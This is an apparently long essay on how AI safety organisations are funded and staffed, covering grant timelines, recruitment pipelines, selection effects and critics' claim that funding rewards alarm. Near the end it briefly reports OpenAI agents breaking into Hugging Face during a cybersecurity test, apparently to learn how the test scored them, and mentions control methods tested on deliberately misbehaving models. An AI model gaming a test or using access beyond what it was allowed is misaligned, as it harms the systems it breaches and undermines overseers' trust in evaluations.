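Grant recipients usually report to the grantmaker on their work and spending, but the public often sees only the recipient's name, the amount and a brief description of the grant's purpose. The Long-Term Future Fund was more open than most. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that it paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, accepted 37% of applications and took a median of 29 days to respond. Even so, 52 recipients asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants, and it posted no narrative report on grants made after March 2024.

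A grantmaker with permanent staff can follow a recipient for years. They can compare results with earlier plans, notice when a good researcher leaves and discuss the next grant before the current one runs out. An organisation that wants its grant renewed has to keep the confidence of those few people.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires a new application for every renewal. Its evaluators change from round to round, and it warns applicants that past support doesn't guarantee more. *SFF is very suboptimal* objects that nobody was responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next. It also argues that evaluators paid too little attention to how long applicants' money would last and whether Good Ventures would pay for the same work. New evaluators can correct an old mistake, but they can also drop a good organisation because they know less about it than their predecessors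 did.

Part of an award may also depend on other donors. In 2025 the fund recommended $9.71 million of its $34.33 million as matching pledges, which pay out only when the recipient raises money elsewhere. The fund wants these pledges to make recipients more independent, and its algorithm boosts applicants who accept them. For an organisation short of cash, though, a matching pledge is worth less than an ordinary grant of the same size.

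### A budget with 14 months of runway

A hypothetical organisation with 20 staff does research, runs a course and advises legislators. It spends $200,000 a year per person, including pay, office space and computing, which comes to $4 million a year, or about $333,000 a month. On 1 January 2027 it has $4.67 million, enough for 14 months. It wants to keep three months' money in reserve so that it can give staff notice and close properly if nobody renews its funding.

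Suppose the Survival and Flourishing Fund keeps its 2026 timetable.

| Date | Money left | Runway | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | $4.67 million | 14 months | The budget starts |
| Late April 2027 | $3.33 million | 10 months | Applications close |
| End of September 2027 | $1.67 million | 5 months | The fund announces its recommendations |
| End of November 2027 | $1 million | 3 months | The organisation must renew its funding or start closing |
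| End of February 2028 | $0 | 0 months | The money runs out |

The organisation has to apply after less than four months. If it waits for the next deadline, in April 2028, it will run out of money first. If it applies on time and the fund rejects it in September, it has two months to find another funder before it must start closing. Coefficient Giving's open calls can take three months, so an application in October might not get an answer until January. A careful director would apply to several grantmakers at the same time.

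Speculation Grants wouldn't help much. One Speculator's entire budget would fund this organisation for only five or six weeks, and most of the Speculation Grants on the fund's 2025 list were under $100,000. Monthly rounds at Lightcone Commons would help more, if they happen, because the organisation would get an answer in three weeks and so could wait until early November to apply.

By April an organisation might have early results from one experiment, a class halfway through the course, a few press mentions and a meeting with a legislator. If it submits a conference paper in May, it might not hear back until September. Citations and any law based on its advice will take longer. It can edit its application after sending it and, unless it is new, can point to work it did in earlier years.

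If the same organisation had a three-year grant, like BlueDot's, and allowed five months for a decision and three for the reserve, it could wait until month 28 to apply and would then have more than two years of work to show. With 14 months of money, it would have to apply by month 6, or by month 4 to meet the fund's yearly deadline.

A fund's total giving does little to help an organisation plan. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and its later figures show that the fund has given more than the top of its estimate in every main round since the second half of 2022. An organisation can still get nothing in a record year, so it can't safely hire based on that trend.

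### Showing results to a grantmaker

Some of this organisation's work is easy to count, but the counts don't show whether it has made a catastrophe less likely.

| Work | Easy to show | Hard to show |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Papers and citations | That AI companies use the method, and that it will work on more capable systems |
| Training | Graduates and the jobs they take | That they wouldn't have entered the field anyway |
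| Press and public education | Articles, interviews and views | That anyone acted differently, and that the action helped |
| Policy | Meetings, and laws or rules adopted | That the organisation caused the change, and that the change reduced the risk |

Halcyon Futures, which starts and funds new organisations in AI safety and related fields, publishes running totals of 30 organisations and companies launched, $500 million in later funding raised and 200 career changes supported. These figures are easy for outsiders to understand and are some evidence of Halcyon's ability to find promising people. But later funding shows mainly that other funders were convinced. When grantmakers treat one another's decisions as evidence, one early judgement can look like several independent ones.

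In global health, a grantmaker can often measure harm directly. For example, after Bangladesh acted against lead in turmeric, researchers could test people's blood for lead. Grantmakers can't measure the harm from an AI catastrophe this way because it hasn't happened.

Even a very successful programme would have almost no visible effect on the record of catastrophes. Suppose a programme has either cut the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.9% or done nothing. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 99.1% if the programme worked and 99% if it didn't. An evaluator who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should, after one year without a catastrophe, raise the probability that the programme worked from 50% to 50.025%. After ten such years, the probability would still be only about 50.25%.

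Evaluators therefore look for evidence on the steps in between. For example, Redwood Research can test whether a method for controlling AI systems catches a model that researchers have instructed to misbehave. A good result is evidence that the method works on that model. To count it as reduced risk, an evaluator also has to believe that future systems might misbehave in a similar way, that the method would still catch them and that companies would pay to use it. Two competent evaluators can agree about the experiment but disagree about these assumptions, and so reach opposite decisions on renewal.

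## How the organisations recruit and keep staff

More money helps the field only if organisations can find people to hire, and nobody knows exactly how many people already work in it. The most detailed recent count, from September 2025, was the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff. Of these, 620 did technical work at 68 organisations and 489 did policy, advocacy or other non-technical work at 45. The compiler searched the web for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, then estimated each one's staff from its website.

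The same person estimated that there were 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff in 2022, which implies growth of about 40% a year. Part of that growth may come from more thorough searching. A curve fitted to the 2025 list gives only 21% a year for technical staff, but the list has just one staff figure for each organisation. A group that now has 30 people therefore seems to be counted as having had 30 when it started, which would understate growth.

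The list also includes about 110 people at AI companies and 135 in government bodies, and without them the total is roughly 860. The compiler entered one group, Apart Research, twice. The list gives a Cambridge centre 25 people, but a member of the centre said that perhaps a quarter of them worked on relevant topics. Someone at Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley said the list gave it 10 people when it had about 18. The same person pointed out that the list left out many academics and Chinese groups.

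The count is also more than a year old. BlueDot Impact now puts the field at "a few thousand people" but doesn't explain how it got that figure. An April 2026 estimate was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical research fellowships during the year, three to four times the number of technical staff on the 2025 list. Some will do more than one fellowship, and some won't find a job in the field. The companies' safety teams remain small. Olson (2026) roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that all their members might fit on one transatlantic flight.

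### From a student group to a job

A common route into the field starts with a course or a university group and continues with a fellowship under an experienced mentor. Some people then live on a grant until they find a job. The founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, was given the book *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. In 2022, with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, he began safety research alongside his doctorate. He joined the MATS fellowship in early 2023 and then started Apollo.

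In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya tells his story and seven others like it. She works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds recruitment and training. The team has 11 staff and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In 2023 it asked 329 people who worked in the field, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. A quarter put a university group among their top four influences, and a fifth named 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. In all, 60% named at least one programme the team was funding.

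The survey left out people who went to the same student groups and then chose other careers, so it can't show how often a group changes what someone does. BlueDot Impact has better evidence because it kept its applications. For its *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*, staff looked up all 342 people they had admitted to that year's course, out of 450 applicants. Of those admitted, 18 were working on AI safety when they applied, and 123 were about two years later.

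Of those 105 people, 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety. The other 20 had different plans or none, and BlueDot believes most of them would not have entered the field without the course. The course cost about £440 a student, so even if it brought only 20 extra people into the field, that would be cheap at around £7,500 each. But BlueDot was evaluating its own course and had no comparison group.

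BlueDot Impact has trained more than 10,000 people, according to its *About us* page. Its courses are free and take 25 to 40 hours. It claims that a quarter of graduates get "impactful roles" within six months. If all 10,000 graduated, that would be 2,500 people, more than twice the 2025 count of the whole field. Either far fewer graduated or BlueDot counts many jobs outside AI risk organisations, including work on biosecurity.

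MATS is much harder to get into. According to an unsigned analysis of applications to MATS (2026), about 2,200 people applied for that summer and 120 received offers, an acceptance rate of 5.5%. Fellows received $15,000 for 12 weeks, $12,000 for computing, and housing, meals and travel. They worked with mentors from organisations such as Redwood Research and METR, and from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

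By then MATS had taken 446 fellows in four years. It says about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded a start-up in the field. The 80% is hard to check. The unsigned analysis includes a survey of alumni, but its summary gives the share working at AI safety organisations as "50–80%+", while its table gives 83% to 100%, depending on the cohort. Alumni who had done well were also more likely to answer. Asked how MATS had helped, 32 people mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. A fellowship is therefore valuable partly because other employers in the field trust it.

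Few fellows have to find a job as soon as the 12 weeks end. MATS (2026) extends more than 80% of fellowships by 6 to 12 months. People can also apply for their own grants, and BlueDot has become a major source of these. By 1 November 2026, Manifund had counted 1,276 BlueDot grants worth a total of $9.15 million, all but 27 of them from that year. They averaged about $7,200, but few were close to that size. BlueDot Impact's *Grants*, which has slightly higher totals, lists 1,359 Rapid Grants averaging about $3,200 and 84 Career Transition Grants averaging about $63,000.

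In September 2026 Coefficient Giving, the field's largest grantmaker, handed its career grants over to BlueDot and gave BlueDot money to run them. Newcomers now apply to BlueDot for these grants instead of to Coefficient Giving.

### What staff could earn elsewhere

Salaries give staff at AI risk organisations a financial reason to exaggerate the danger only if they would earn less in another job.

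For people starting out, the closest comparison is between MATS and Anthropic's own fellowship. MATS will pay $6,400 a month in its winter 2027 programme. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial web page, lists Anthropic's stipend as $3,850 a week. The page may contain mistakes, though its figure for computing, about $15,000 a month, matches Anthropic's. For experienced staff, Manifund found three advertised jobs at Survival and Flourishing Corp.

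| Position | Advertised pay | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| MATS fellow | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | $6,400 |
| Anthropic fellow | $3,850 a week | about $16,700 |
| Product manager, Survival and Flourishing Corp | $100,000 to $150,000 a year | $8,300 to $12,500 |
| Engineer, Survival and Flourishing Corp | $250,000 to $350,000 a year | $20,800 to $29,200 |

Anthropic's fellows get about 2.6 times as much cash, though free housing in Berkeley or London makes up part of the difference. The gap can be far wider for senior researchers, since Berger said company safety teams can pay millions of dollars a year. Someone who earns $300,000 at a non-profit and could earn $1 million at a company gives up $700,000 every year. If money were their main motive, they would take the company job, where they could still do safety research. Only a few people get such offers, but some junior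 researchers can also move to a company. According to the unofficial page, over 40% of Anthropic's first group of fellows joined it full-time.

Non-technical staff vary in how easily they could work outside the field. Accountants and lawyers have skills that any employer can use, and AI risk organisations often hire them from outside the field. People who run fellowships or advise donors are useful mainly because they know the field's people, ideas and funders, and most of that knowledge would be of little use to an employer elsewhere. They probably have the most to lose if the field shrinks. While it grows, they are in a strong position. Organisations report that hundreds of people apply for such jobs but almost none are suitable.

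### Moving between funders, recipients and companies

People in the field often move between organisations, and some have roles at two at once. Michael Belinsky led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences until July 2026, when he left for the OpenAI Foundation. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and sits on the advisory board of the Schmidt Sciences programme. An archived MATS page lists an alumnus who was a researcher at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit, while helping to choose the Long-Term Future Fund's grants.

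Training programmes bring many of these people together. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* describes how Jake Mendel, who makes technical grants at Coefficient Giving, mentors fellows who help him investigate possible grants and draft calls for proposals. MATS is one of the largest recipients of Coefficient Giving's training money. BlueDot's chief executive is also a MATS mentor and offers to help fellows bring more people into the field.

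Some people trained with donors' money go on to work for AI companies. One person Asya cites ran Harvard's AI safety group, interned at Redwood Research and then joined OpenAI. In 2024 MATS reported that two of its alumni were working at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage of training that gives a model most of its abilities. One of them also did safety work. They were only two of several hundred alumni, but a donor who wanted to slow AI development would not have meant to pay for their training.

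Movement between organisations makes people less dependent on any single employer. It also means that a researcher who criticises another organisation may later need a job or a grant from someone who works there.

### The selection effect

Most people who work on AI risk could agree that the risk is high without anyone having pressed them to say so. People who already believe this may apply for jobs more often, or organisations may hire and fund them more often, which is called a selection effect. Pressure can also affect people once they have the job. A researcher who begins to doubt the risk might keep quiet, or stop pursuing the doubt, to protect their career.

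If selection explains the agreement, new staff will already differ from other qualified people on their first day, whereas pressure would change their views or public statements after they join. The two also need different remedies, because a guaranteed salary for life would remove much of the pressure but would not change who applied.

Suppose 10,000 people are qualified to work in the field. A fifth of them think the risk is high, half think it is low and the rest are unsure. The rates in this table are invented.

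| View of the risk | Qualified people | Share who apply | Applicants | Share of applicants hired | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Unsure | 3,000 | 1% | 30 | 10% | 3 |
| Low | 5,000 | 0.2% | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | | **240** | | **44** |

Among qualified people, 20% think the risk is high, compared with 91% of staff. Most of this difference arises before employers choose whom to hire, because people who think the risk is high make up 83% of applicants. If an employer ignored beliefs and hired 10% of applicants from each group, 83% of its staff would think the risk is high.

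The effects of applying and hiring multiply:

odds among staff = odds in the population × ratio of application rates × ratio of hiring rates

Here the odds are the number of people who think the risk is high divided by the number who think it is low. They start at 2,000 ÷ 5,000, or 0.4. People who think the risk is high apply 50 times as often and succeed twice as often, so the odds among staff are 0.4 × 50 × 2 = 40. Departures can raise the share of convinced staff further. For example, if 91% of staff are convinced, and each year 5% of them and 30% of the others leave without being replaced, the convinced share rises to 96% in three years.

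The 91% agreement is therefore very weak evidence about the risk itself. Given the same starting views and rates, the organisation would have hired the same 44 people whether or not the danger was real. The agreement also doesn't show that funding has corrupted anyone, because nobody in the example has changed their mind.

Programmes select for interest in the problem. MATS told applicants to an earlier cohort that it wanted "strong motivation to pursue a career" in the field. In *Career Transition Grants*, BlueDot Impact asks applicants for evidence that they are already moving into the work and a credible account of how their plans would reduce the risk of catastrophe. For senior operations jobs, organisations usually want someone who has experience and shares their aims, but they reportedly find mostly committed juniors and experienced people who don't share those aims.

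A selection rule that doesn't involve beliefs can have a similar effect. In summer 2026 MATS gave research skill half the weight in its score for applicants to its empirical track. It then multiplied the research part by 1 if an applicant's experience closely matched the projects on offer, and by 0.6 if it was distant. An applicant who scored 80 for research would therefore get 40 points towards the total with closely matching experience, but 24 with distant experience. Preferring relevant experience is reasonable, but many people who have it will have sought it out because they were already worried about AI.

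Mentors rate fellows on "mission alignment" as well as on their research, according to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026). If a low rating makes it harder to get an extension or a reference, fellows could feel pressure to agree with the mission and might hide their doubts.

BlueDot's course is the best evidence here on when people make up their minds. Of the 105 people who entered the field, 85 had wanted to do so before the course began, so selection explains more of the result than the course itself does. But someone can want to work on AI safety without thinking that catastrophe is likely. Some of the 85 may have been persuaded earlier, in a student group or by a book. One of Asya's examples, who now makes videos for 80,000 Hours, came out of a 2022 workshop persuaded that AI safety was a big deal. A good part of the agreement may come from people being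 convinced by arguments, rather than from selection or pressure.

### The field's culture, and whether other fields differ

In 2024, Ahmed and colleagues examined the field's culture through its online forums, forecasting, prize competitions and field-building. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) cites their work for the criticism that AI safety's ties to effective altruism and the related movements of longtermism and rationalism have made the field ideologically homogeneous and kept outsiders out. Longtermism gives great moral weight to the distant future, and rationalism is an online community devoted to better reasoning.

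A forum or a prize could produce this sameness in several ways. A forum attracts people who already share its concerns, but it may also persuade newcomers and put off people who disagree. A prize for work on controlling AI systems will draw few entries from people who think the systems don't need to be controlled. A study of these institutions can show how ideas spread through the field, but to find out how much of the sameness comes from who joins and how much from pressure on members, researchers would need to record people's views before they joined and again several years later, and to follow some people who never joined.

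Bo and colleagues add that AI safety has since broadened in response to such criticism, for instance by including more work on governance. In their survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, technical researchers valued studies of human subjects less than their colleagues did and worked less often with people from other disciplines. Researchers' training, like ideology, can therefore narrow a field.

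Defenders can reply that every specialist field selects for people who think its subject matters. Seismologists mostly think earthquakes deserve study, and nobody dismisses their findings for that reason. Someone who has spent years on a problem may also be more worried about it because they understand it better.

This is a good answer to anyone who treats the agreement as proof of bias, but a weaker defence of the agreement itself. If a seismologist overestimates how often earthquakes happen, the records will eventually show the error, whoever their colleagues are. Researchers on AI catastrophe have no such record, so they depend more on other people to check their work, and colleagues who were drawn to the field by the same assumption are less likely to question it.

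In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten papers on how to make AI systems behave as intended. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With only ten papers and one person coding them, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations in some depth.

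## The charge that funding rewards keeping the alarm going

Weak outside checks matter more if researchers also have a financial reason to favour one answer. Critics make the incentive charge, which is that AI risk organisations overstate the danger of AI catastrophe, or keep it under discussion, because their income depends on it.

### How the critics put it

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, made the best-known version of the charge in June 2023, in an essay on the website of his firm, a16z. He borrowed economists' division of people who campaign for new laws into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", names that refer to American Prohibition. In his version, the Baptists spread the moral panic, while the Bootleggers earn money from the regulation that follows (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Andreessen thought that anyone with a salary or grant "to foster AI panic" was probably a Bootlegger. He wrote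 that AI safety experts and risk researchers "are paid to be doomers, and their statements should be processed appropriately."

The comparison with bootleggers is loose, because a bootlegger made money from alcohol being illegal and so wanted prohibition to pass and stay in force, whereas a researcher who lives on donations could lose income if a new law dealt with the danger. Andreessen also gave two explanations unrelated to grants. He thought some people who build AI exaggerate its danger to make their work sound important, and that others belong to something like an apocalyptic cult. He accepted that attacking people's motives wasn't enough, and went on to argue that AI has no goals and so can't want to kill anyone.

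Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, focused more on money. In *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, published in Techdirt in April 2023, she accused Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, of using fear to market real products. She was more critical of people for whom panic is "their product, their main career, and their source of income". Her main examples were Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). She predicted that they would never admit they had been wrong if no catastrophe came.

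Weiss-Blatt used "AI Panic Marketing" for the companies' version and "Panic-as-a-Business" for people who make a living from the warning itself. A year later, *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) repeated both labels and applied "Panic-as-a-Business" to effective altruism's network of organisations.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, wrote in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in The Batch, that he had seen people start with mild statements about AI's dangers, receive "attention, praise or other rewards", and become more alarmist. He thought some of them then kept going because they wanted to stay consistent with their earlier statements. Most of the other incentives he listed apply to companies, such as the hope that strict rules will burden their competitors. Ng also warned that any particular person's motives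 are hard to guess, and said he preferred to argue about policies on their merits.

These observations and arguments come from three critics who already thought the warnings were exaggerated. None of them measured whether an organisation became more alarmist when its income was at stake.

### Lying, selection and goal displacement

The charge that funding rewards alarm is easy to confuse with other explanations of why an organisation keeps warning about AI risk. Suppose a researcher runs an experiment and finds that an AI model is safer than her colleagues expected.

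| Explanation | What happens to the reassuring result |
|---|---|
| Lying | She believes the result but tells donors that the model is dangerous. |
| Incentive charge | She distrusts the result, reruns the experiment until it looks worse, and sincerely thinks she is being careful. |
| Selection effect | She reports the result, but her colleagues give it little weight because they were all worried about AI before they joined. |
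| Goal displacement | She reports the result, and her director looks for another danger so that the organisation can carry on. |

The charge doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, a 2023 opinion piece in TheWrap, accepted that people might fear AI in good faith, but objected that large companies were exploiting those fears.

It also means that sincerity is a poor defence. A researcher can be sincere and still check a reassuring result three times and an alarming one once. To find this bias, an outsider would have to compare how she treated the two results, which usually requires access to her unpublished work.

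### Clay Shirky and the March of Dimes

People suspected organisations of prolonging the problems they exist to solve long before anyone funded AI risk research. The writer Clay Shirky said, "Institutions will try to preserve the problem to which they are the solution." In *Institutions will try to preserve the problem*, Popik traces the remark to a conference talk on 14 March 2010.

Kevin Kelly named the idea that institutions try to preserve the problems they exist to solve in The Technium's *The Shirky Principle*, using trade unions as his example. Workers formed unions to counter the power of management. In Kelly's account, companies now feel they need management to deal with unions, so each side keeps the other going. He thought institutions usually preserve problems "inadvertently". Techdirt's *Institutions Will Seek To Preserve The Problem* paired the idea with an older remark by the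 novelist Upton Sinclair, that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it.

Sinclair's remark is closer to the incentive charge. AI risk organisations mostly don't build the systems they warn about, so they can't sustain the danger the way Kelly's unions sustain management, but they could sustain belief in it.

The March of Dimes is the classic case of an organisation whose original problem was solved. Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, to fight polio. Valiunas writes in The New Atlantis that, in an opinion poll in the early 1950s, Americans feared only nuclear war more than polio, and he credits this partly to the foundation's skill at publicity. A large epidemic in 1952 killed more than 3,000 people, but ten times as many died of pneumonia that year and seventy times as many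 of cancer. Deaths are an incomplete measure, because polio also left many children paralysed, but the figures suggest that a charity's publicity can make people fear a disease more than its death toll alone would justify.

The same foundation then paid for the vaccine that removed its reason to exist. On 12 April 1955 its president, Basil O'Connor, announced that Jonas Salk's vaccine worked. When reporters asked what the foundation would do next, he said it was considering mental health, according to an oral history at Columbia University.

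David Sills, a researcher at Columbia, published a book-length study of the foundation's volunteers in 1957, before the foundation had settled on a new cause. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* says the foundation had to face the question of what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once they have done the job. Time's *Medicine* column wrote of a "roar of speculation" about the foundation's plans.

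The foundation dropped infantile paralysis from its name after 20 years and took on much more common diseases. Time reported that this started a fight with another large foundation over which of them had "the franchise" in one of these fields. By then the foundation had raised $560 million and spent $34 million of it, about 6%, on the research that produced the vaccine and other advances. Decades later, as the March of Dimes, it was running a $75 million campaign on premature birth.

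Sociologists call it goal succession when an organisation achieves its aim and adopts another. The case supports the idea that organisations try to survive, but counts against the idea that they prolong the problems they were set up to solve, since the foundation did more than almost anyone to end polio.

It had little chance to hide its success, though, because the results of the vaccine's field trials were public and doctors could count polio cases in the following years. An AI risk organisation might never get such a clear signal that the danger had passed.

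### The argument in six steps

The critics rarely set out their reasoning in full. A complete version would look like this:

1. AI risk organisations' income depends on donors believing that the risk is large and unsolved.
2. The organisations help to shape that belief.
3. No outside result reliably corrects them if they exaggerate.
4. Staff therefore drift towards alarm, or organisations that stay calm lose money to those that don't.
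5. As a result, the organisations' claims exceed the evidence.
6. Outsiders should therefore discount those claims.

Steps 1 to 4 are about an incentive and how people might respond to it. The claim that anyone has exaggerated comes only in step 5. A critic who proved that the incentive exists would still need evidence on what the organisations publish.

### Whether donors pay for alarm

The field's main donors were convinced of the danger before most of today's organisations existed. Open Philanthropy, for example, took up the cause in 2016. Donors also have other uses for their money. Moskovitz and Tuna, who also fund work on lead poisoning and farmed animals, gain nothing from paying to solve a problem that doesn't exist. If they came to think the danger was small, they could move the money to another cause the next year.

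Critics can argue that this freedom supports their charge. A donor can decide in one meeting to switch from AI to malaria, but an organisation whose staff have spent ten years on AI can't. The organisation therefore has a greater need for the donor to stay worried when the donor can easily leave. A donor who was convinced years ago may also not look hard at new evidence.

Donors also have to believe more than step 1 states. Under Coefficient Giving's criteria, they must think that the risk is large and that money can reduce it. Suppose one organisation tells a donor that the chance of catastrophe is 20% and that $1 million would cut it by a thousandth of its size, or 0.02 percentage points. Another says that the chance is 99% but that hardly anything can be done, so $1 million would cut it by only a hundred-thousandth of its size. That is about 0.001 percentage points, a twentieth as much.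 The most frightening message is therefore a bad way to raise money if it makes the problem look hopeless. The best fundraising message is that the danger is serious and that this particular organisation can reduce it.

Also, when an organisation raises general alarm, most of the financial benefit goes to others. Suppose an organisation spends $4 million a year in a field where the main grantmakers expect to give $1.85 billion. If its warnings persuaded donors to add $10 million to the field, and grantmakers divided the money in proportion to current budgets, it would receive about $22,000. It could gain far more by convincing one grantmaker that its research is unusually good. Organisations therefore have a stronger financial incentive to exaggerate the value of their own work than to exaggerate the overall risk, unless they are large or warning about the risk is their main work.

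The charge fits the Future of Life Institute (FLI) poorly. Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors report that Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it $665.8 million in a joke cryptocurrency. FLI had already received this money when it published its open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, so it had little need to frighten donors. Financial need is therefore a poor explanation for the letter, though habit, conviction or a desire for attention could still have motivated it.

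### Whether the organisations shape what donors believe

Large donors check what applicants tell them. Coefficient Giving employs its own analysts, and in 2016 Karnofsky tested his views with AI researchers outside his circle. A grantmaker can compare several organisations' claims, ask a sceptic to review them and turn down applicants whose claims are weak.

Critics answer that these analysts come from the same community as the applicants. They read the same forums, and some analysts mentor fellows in programmes that their employer pays for. The analysts' jobs also depend on there being good AI grants to make, although Coefficient Giving works on other causes and could move some of them to those.

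The critics' own history of the field suggests that donors influenced the organisations, rather than the reverse. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues say that Open Philanthropy spent nearly half a billion dollars on creating a supply of people to work on rogue AI. They also quote Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student at Princeton, who said that interest in the subject had been "very strategically funded" by organisations already concerned about it. If so, donors who were already convinced created the organisations, which didn't need to persuade them. The field would then depend on its donors' opinions, which is a separate complaint.

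Step 2 is more plausible for donors with new fortunes from AI shares, who are likely to rely on the few advisers already working in the field.

The organisations also influence the public, partly by collecting famous names. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite two researchers, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, who interviewed early signatories of FLI's letter. Most did not expect the apocalyptic scenarios in parts of the letter, and one disagreed with almost every line. A donor who saw the list of names could easily have overestimated how many experts feared extinction.

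This evidence doesn't apply to the other well-known letter of 2023, which the Center for AI Safety released in May. That letter was a single sentence comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so the people who signed it almost certainly knew what it was about.

### Whether anything corrects an exaggerated warning

Andreessen asked what would falsify the hypothesis that AI will kill everyone, and how anyone would know the danger was getting close. He said these questions went mostly unanswered.

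Nobody can test the final catastrophe in advance, but researchers can test claims about the steps that might lead to it. For example, they can check a forecast that AI agents will be able to break into well-defended computers by a certain date. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test scored them. This resembles the reward tampering that Karnofsky warned of in 2016. The heads of METR and Apollo Research later testified at a Senate hearing on rogue AI, according to thezvi, the newsletter of Zvi Mowshowitz, who is himself worried about AI.

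These events make it harder to say that the warnings have no basis in real events, but they don't show that an AI system will try to kill people. An agent that breaks into a company to understand a test is much less dangerous than one that can defeat every attempt to stop it, and the break-in is only weak evidence about how likely the more dangerous kind is.

Critics can also fairly reply that worried researchers treat a break-in as support for their view, but few of them would lower their estimate of the risk much after a year without incidents. In theory they should lower it a little, because if incidents are more likely when the risk is high, their absence is evidence that the risk is lower.

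An organisation can meet this objection by publishing a list of tests for the next two years, the results it expects, and how much it will lower its estimate if the results are better than expected. Outsiders could then hold it to that commitment. Without such a commitment, step 3 is roughly right about the probability of catastrophe but increasingly wrong about what AI systems can do and how they behave.

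### Whether staff and organisations respond

Many technical researchers could earn far more at an AI company, so money alone is unlikely to keep them in a non-profit. Some people have given up jobs because of their fears. Robert O'Callahan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, had a salary that gave him a reason to stay calm, but he resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to speed up AI, which he thought was already moving too fast.

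This defence doesn't apply to staff with fewer options outside the field. It also doesn't address Ng's point, which is mainly about attention and praise. A researcher who turned down a large salary may still care a great deal about being invited to testify, having a large audience or keeping the respect of friends who work on the same problem.

The share of alarmist organisations in a field can also grow even if every director is sincere and nobody changes their mind. Suppose a field has 50 alarmist organisations and 50 cautious ones, and each year funders renew 95% of the alarmist organisations and 85% of the cautious ones. If no new organisations start, about 39 alarmist and 22 cautious ones will be left after five years, and the alarmist share will have risen from 50% to 64%.

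These rates are invented, and the result depends on funders preferring alarm. In 2026, however, Survival and Flourishing Corp held back some grants partly because it feared inflaming public debate, so an advocacy group that had become more alarmist to please funders would have misjudged this one.

News editors reward alarm more consistently. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote an editor at The Guardian who said worst-case AI scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as best-case ones. An organisation that counts press mentions among its results has a reason to supply frightening material, even if its donor would prefer something calmer. A research group that grantmakers judge on its experiments has less reason to do so. The charge is therefore more plausible for public advocacy than for the field as a whole.

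### From an incentive to an exaggeration

An incentive to exaggerate doesn't show that anyone has done so. Doctors in many countries earn more when they operate, but some patients do need surgery. Exaggeration also carries risks. An organisation that raises false alarms can lose the trust of officials, companies and careful donors, and a researcher who overstates a result may find it hard to get a job elsewhere.

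An organisation could mislead people without publishing anything false. Suppose it runs 20 tests for dangerous behaviour on a harmless model, and each test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the organisation publishes only the tests that raise an alarm, readers will see an accurate description of a real experiment and reach the wrong conclusion. They would be much less likely to make that mistake if it also published the reassuring results.

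Testing step 5 therefore requires comparing what organisations claimed with what happened, and checking whether reassuring results reached the public. The salaries and grants that critics examine can't settle the question, and neither can the honest staff that defenders point to.

### How much to discount a warning

If an organisation's claims do lean towards alarm, how much less an outsider should believe them depends on how often the organisation would warn if the risk were low.

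In a hypothetical case, an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk from AI is high, then hears an organisation warn that it is. If the risk is high, there is a 95% chance that the organisation would warn. If the risk is low, there is still an 80% chance, because its staff are inclined to worry and its donors expect warnings.

Out of 1,000 such cases, the risk is high in 100 and low in 900. The organisation would warn in 95 of the 100 high-risk cases and in 720 of the 900 low-risk ones. That makes 815 warnings, of which 95 are correct. After hearing a warning, the outsider should therefore put the chance that the risk is high at 95 ÷ 815, or about 12%.

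A more selective organisation would also warn with probability 0.95 if the risk were high, but with probability only 0.30 if it were low. It would give 95 correct warnings and 270 false ones, and its warning should raise the outsider's estimate from 10% to 95 ÷ 365, or about 26%.

| Organisation | Warns if risk is high | Warns if risk is low | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after reassurance |
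|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclined to warn | 95% | 80% | 12% | 2.7% |
| More selective | 95% | 30% | 26% | 0.8% |

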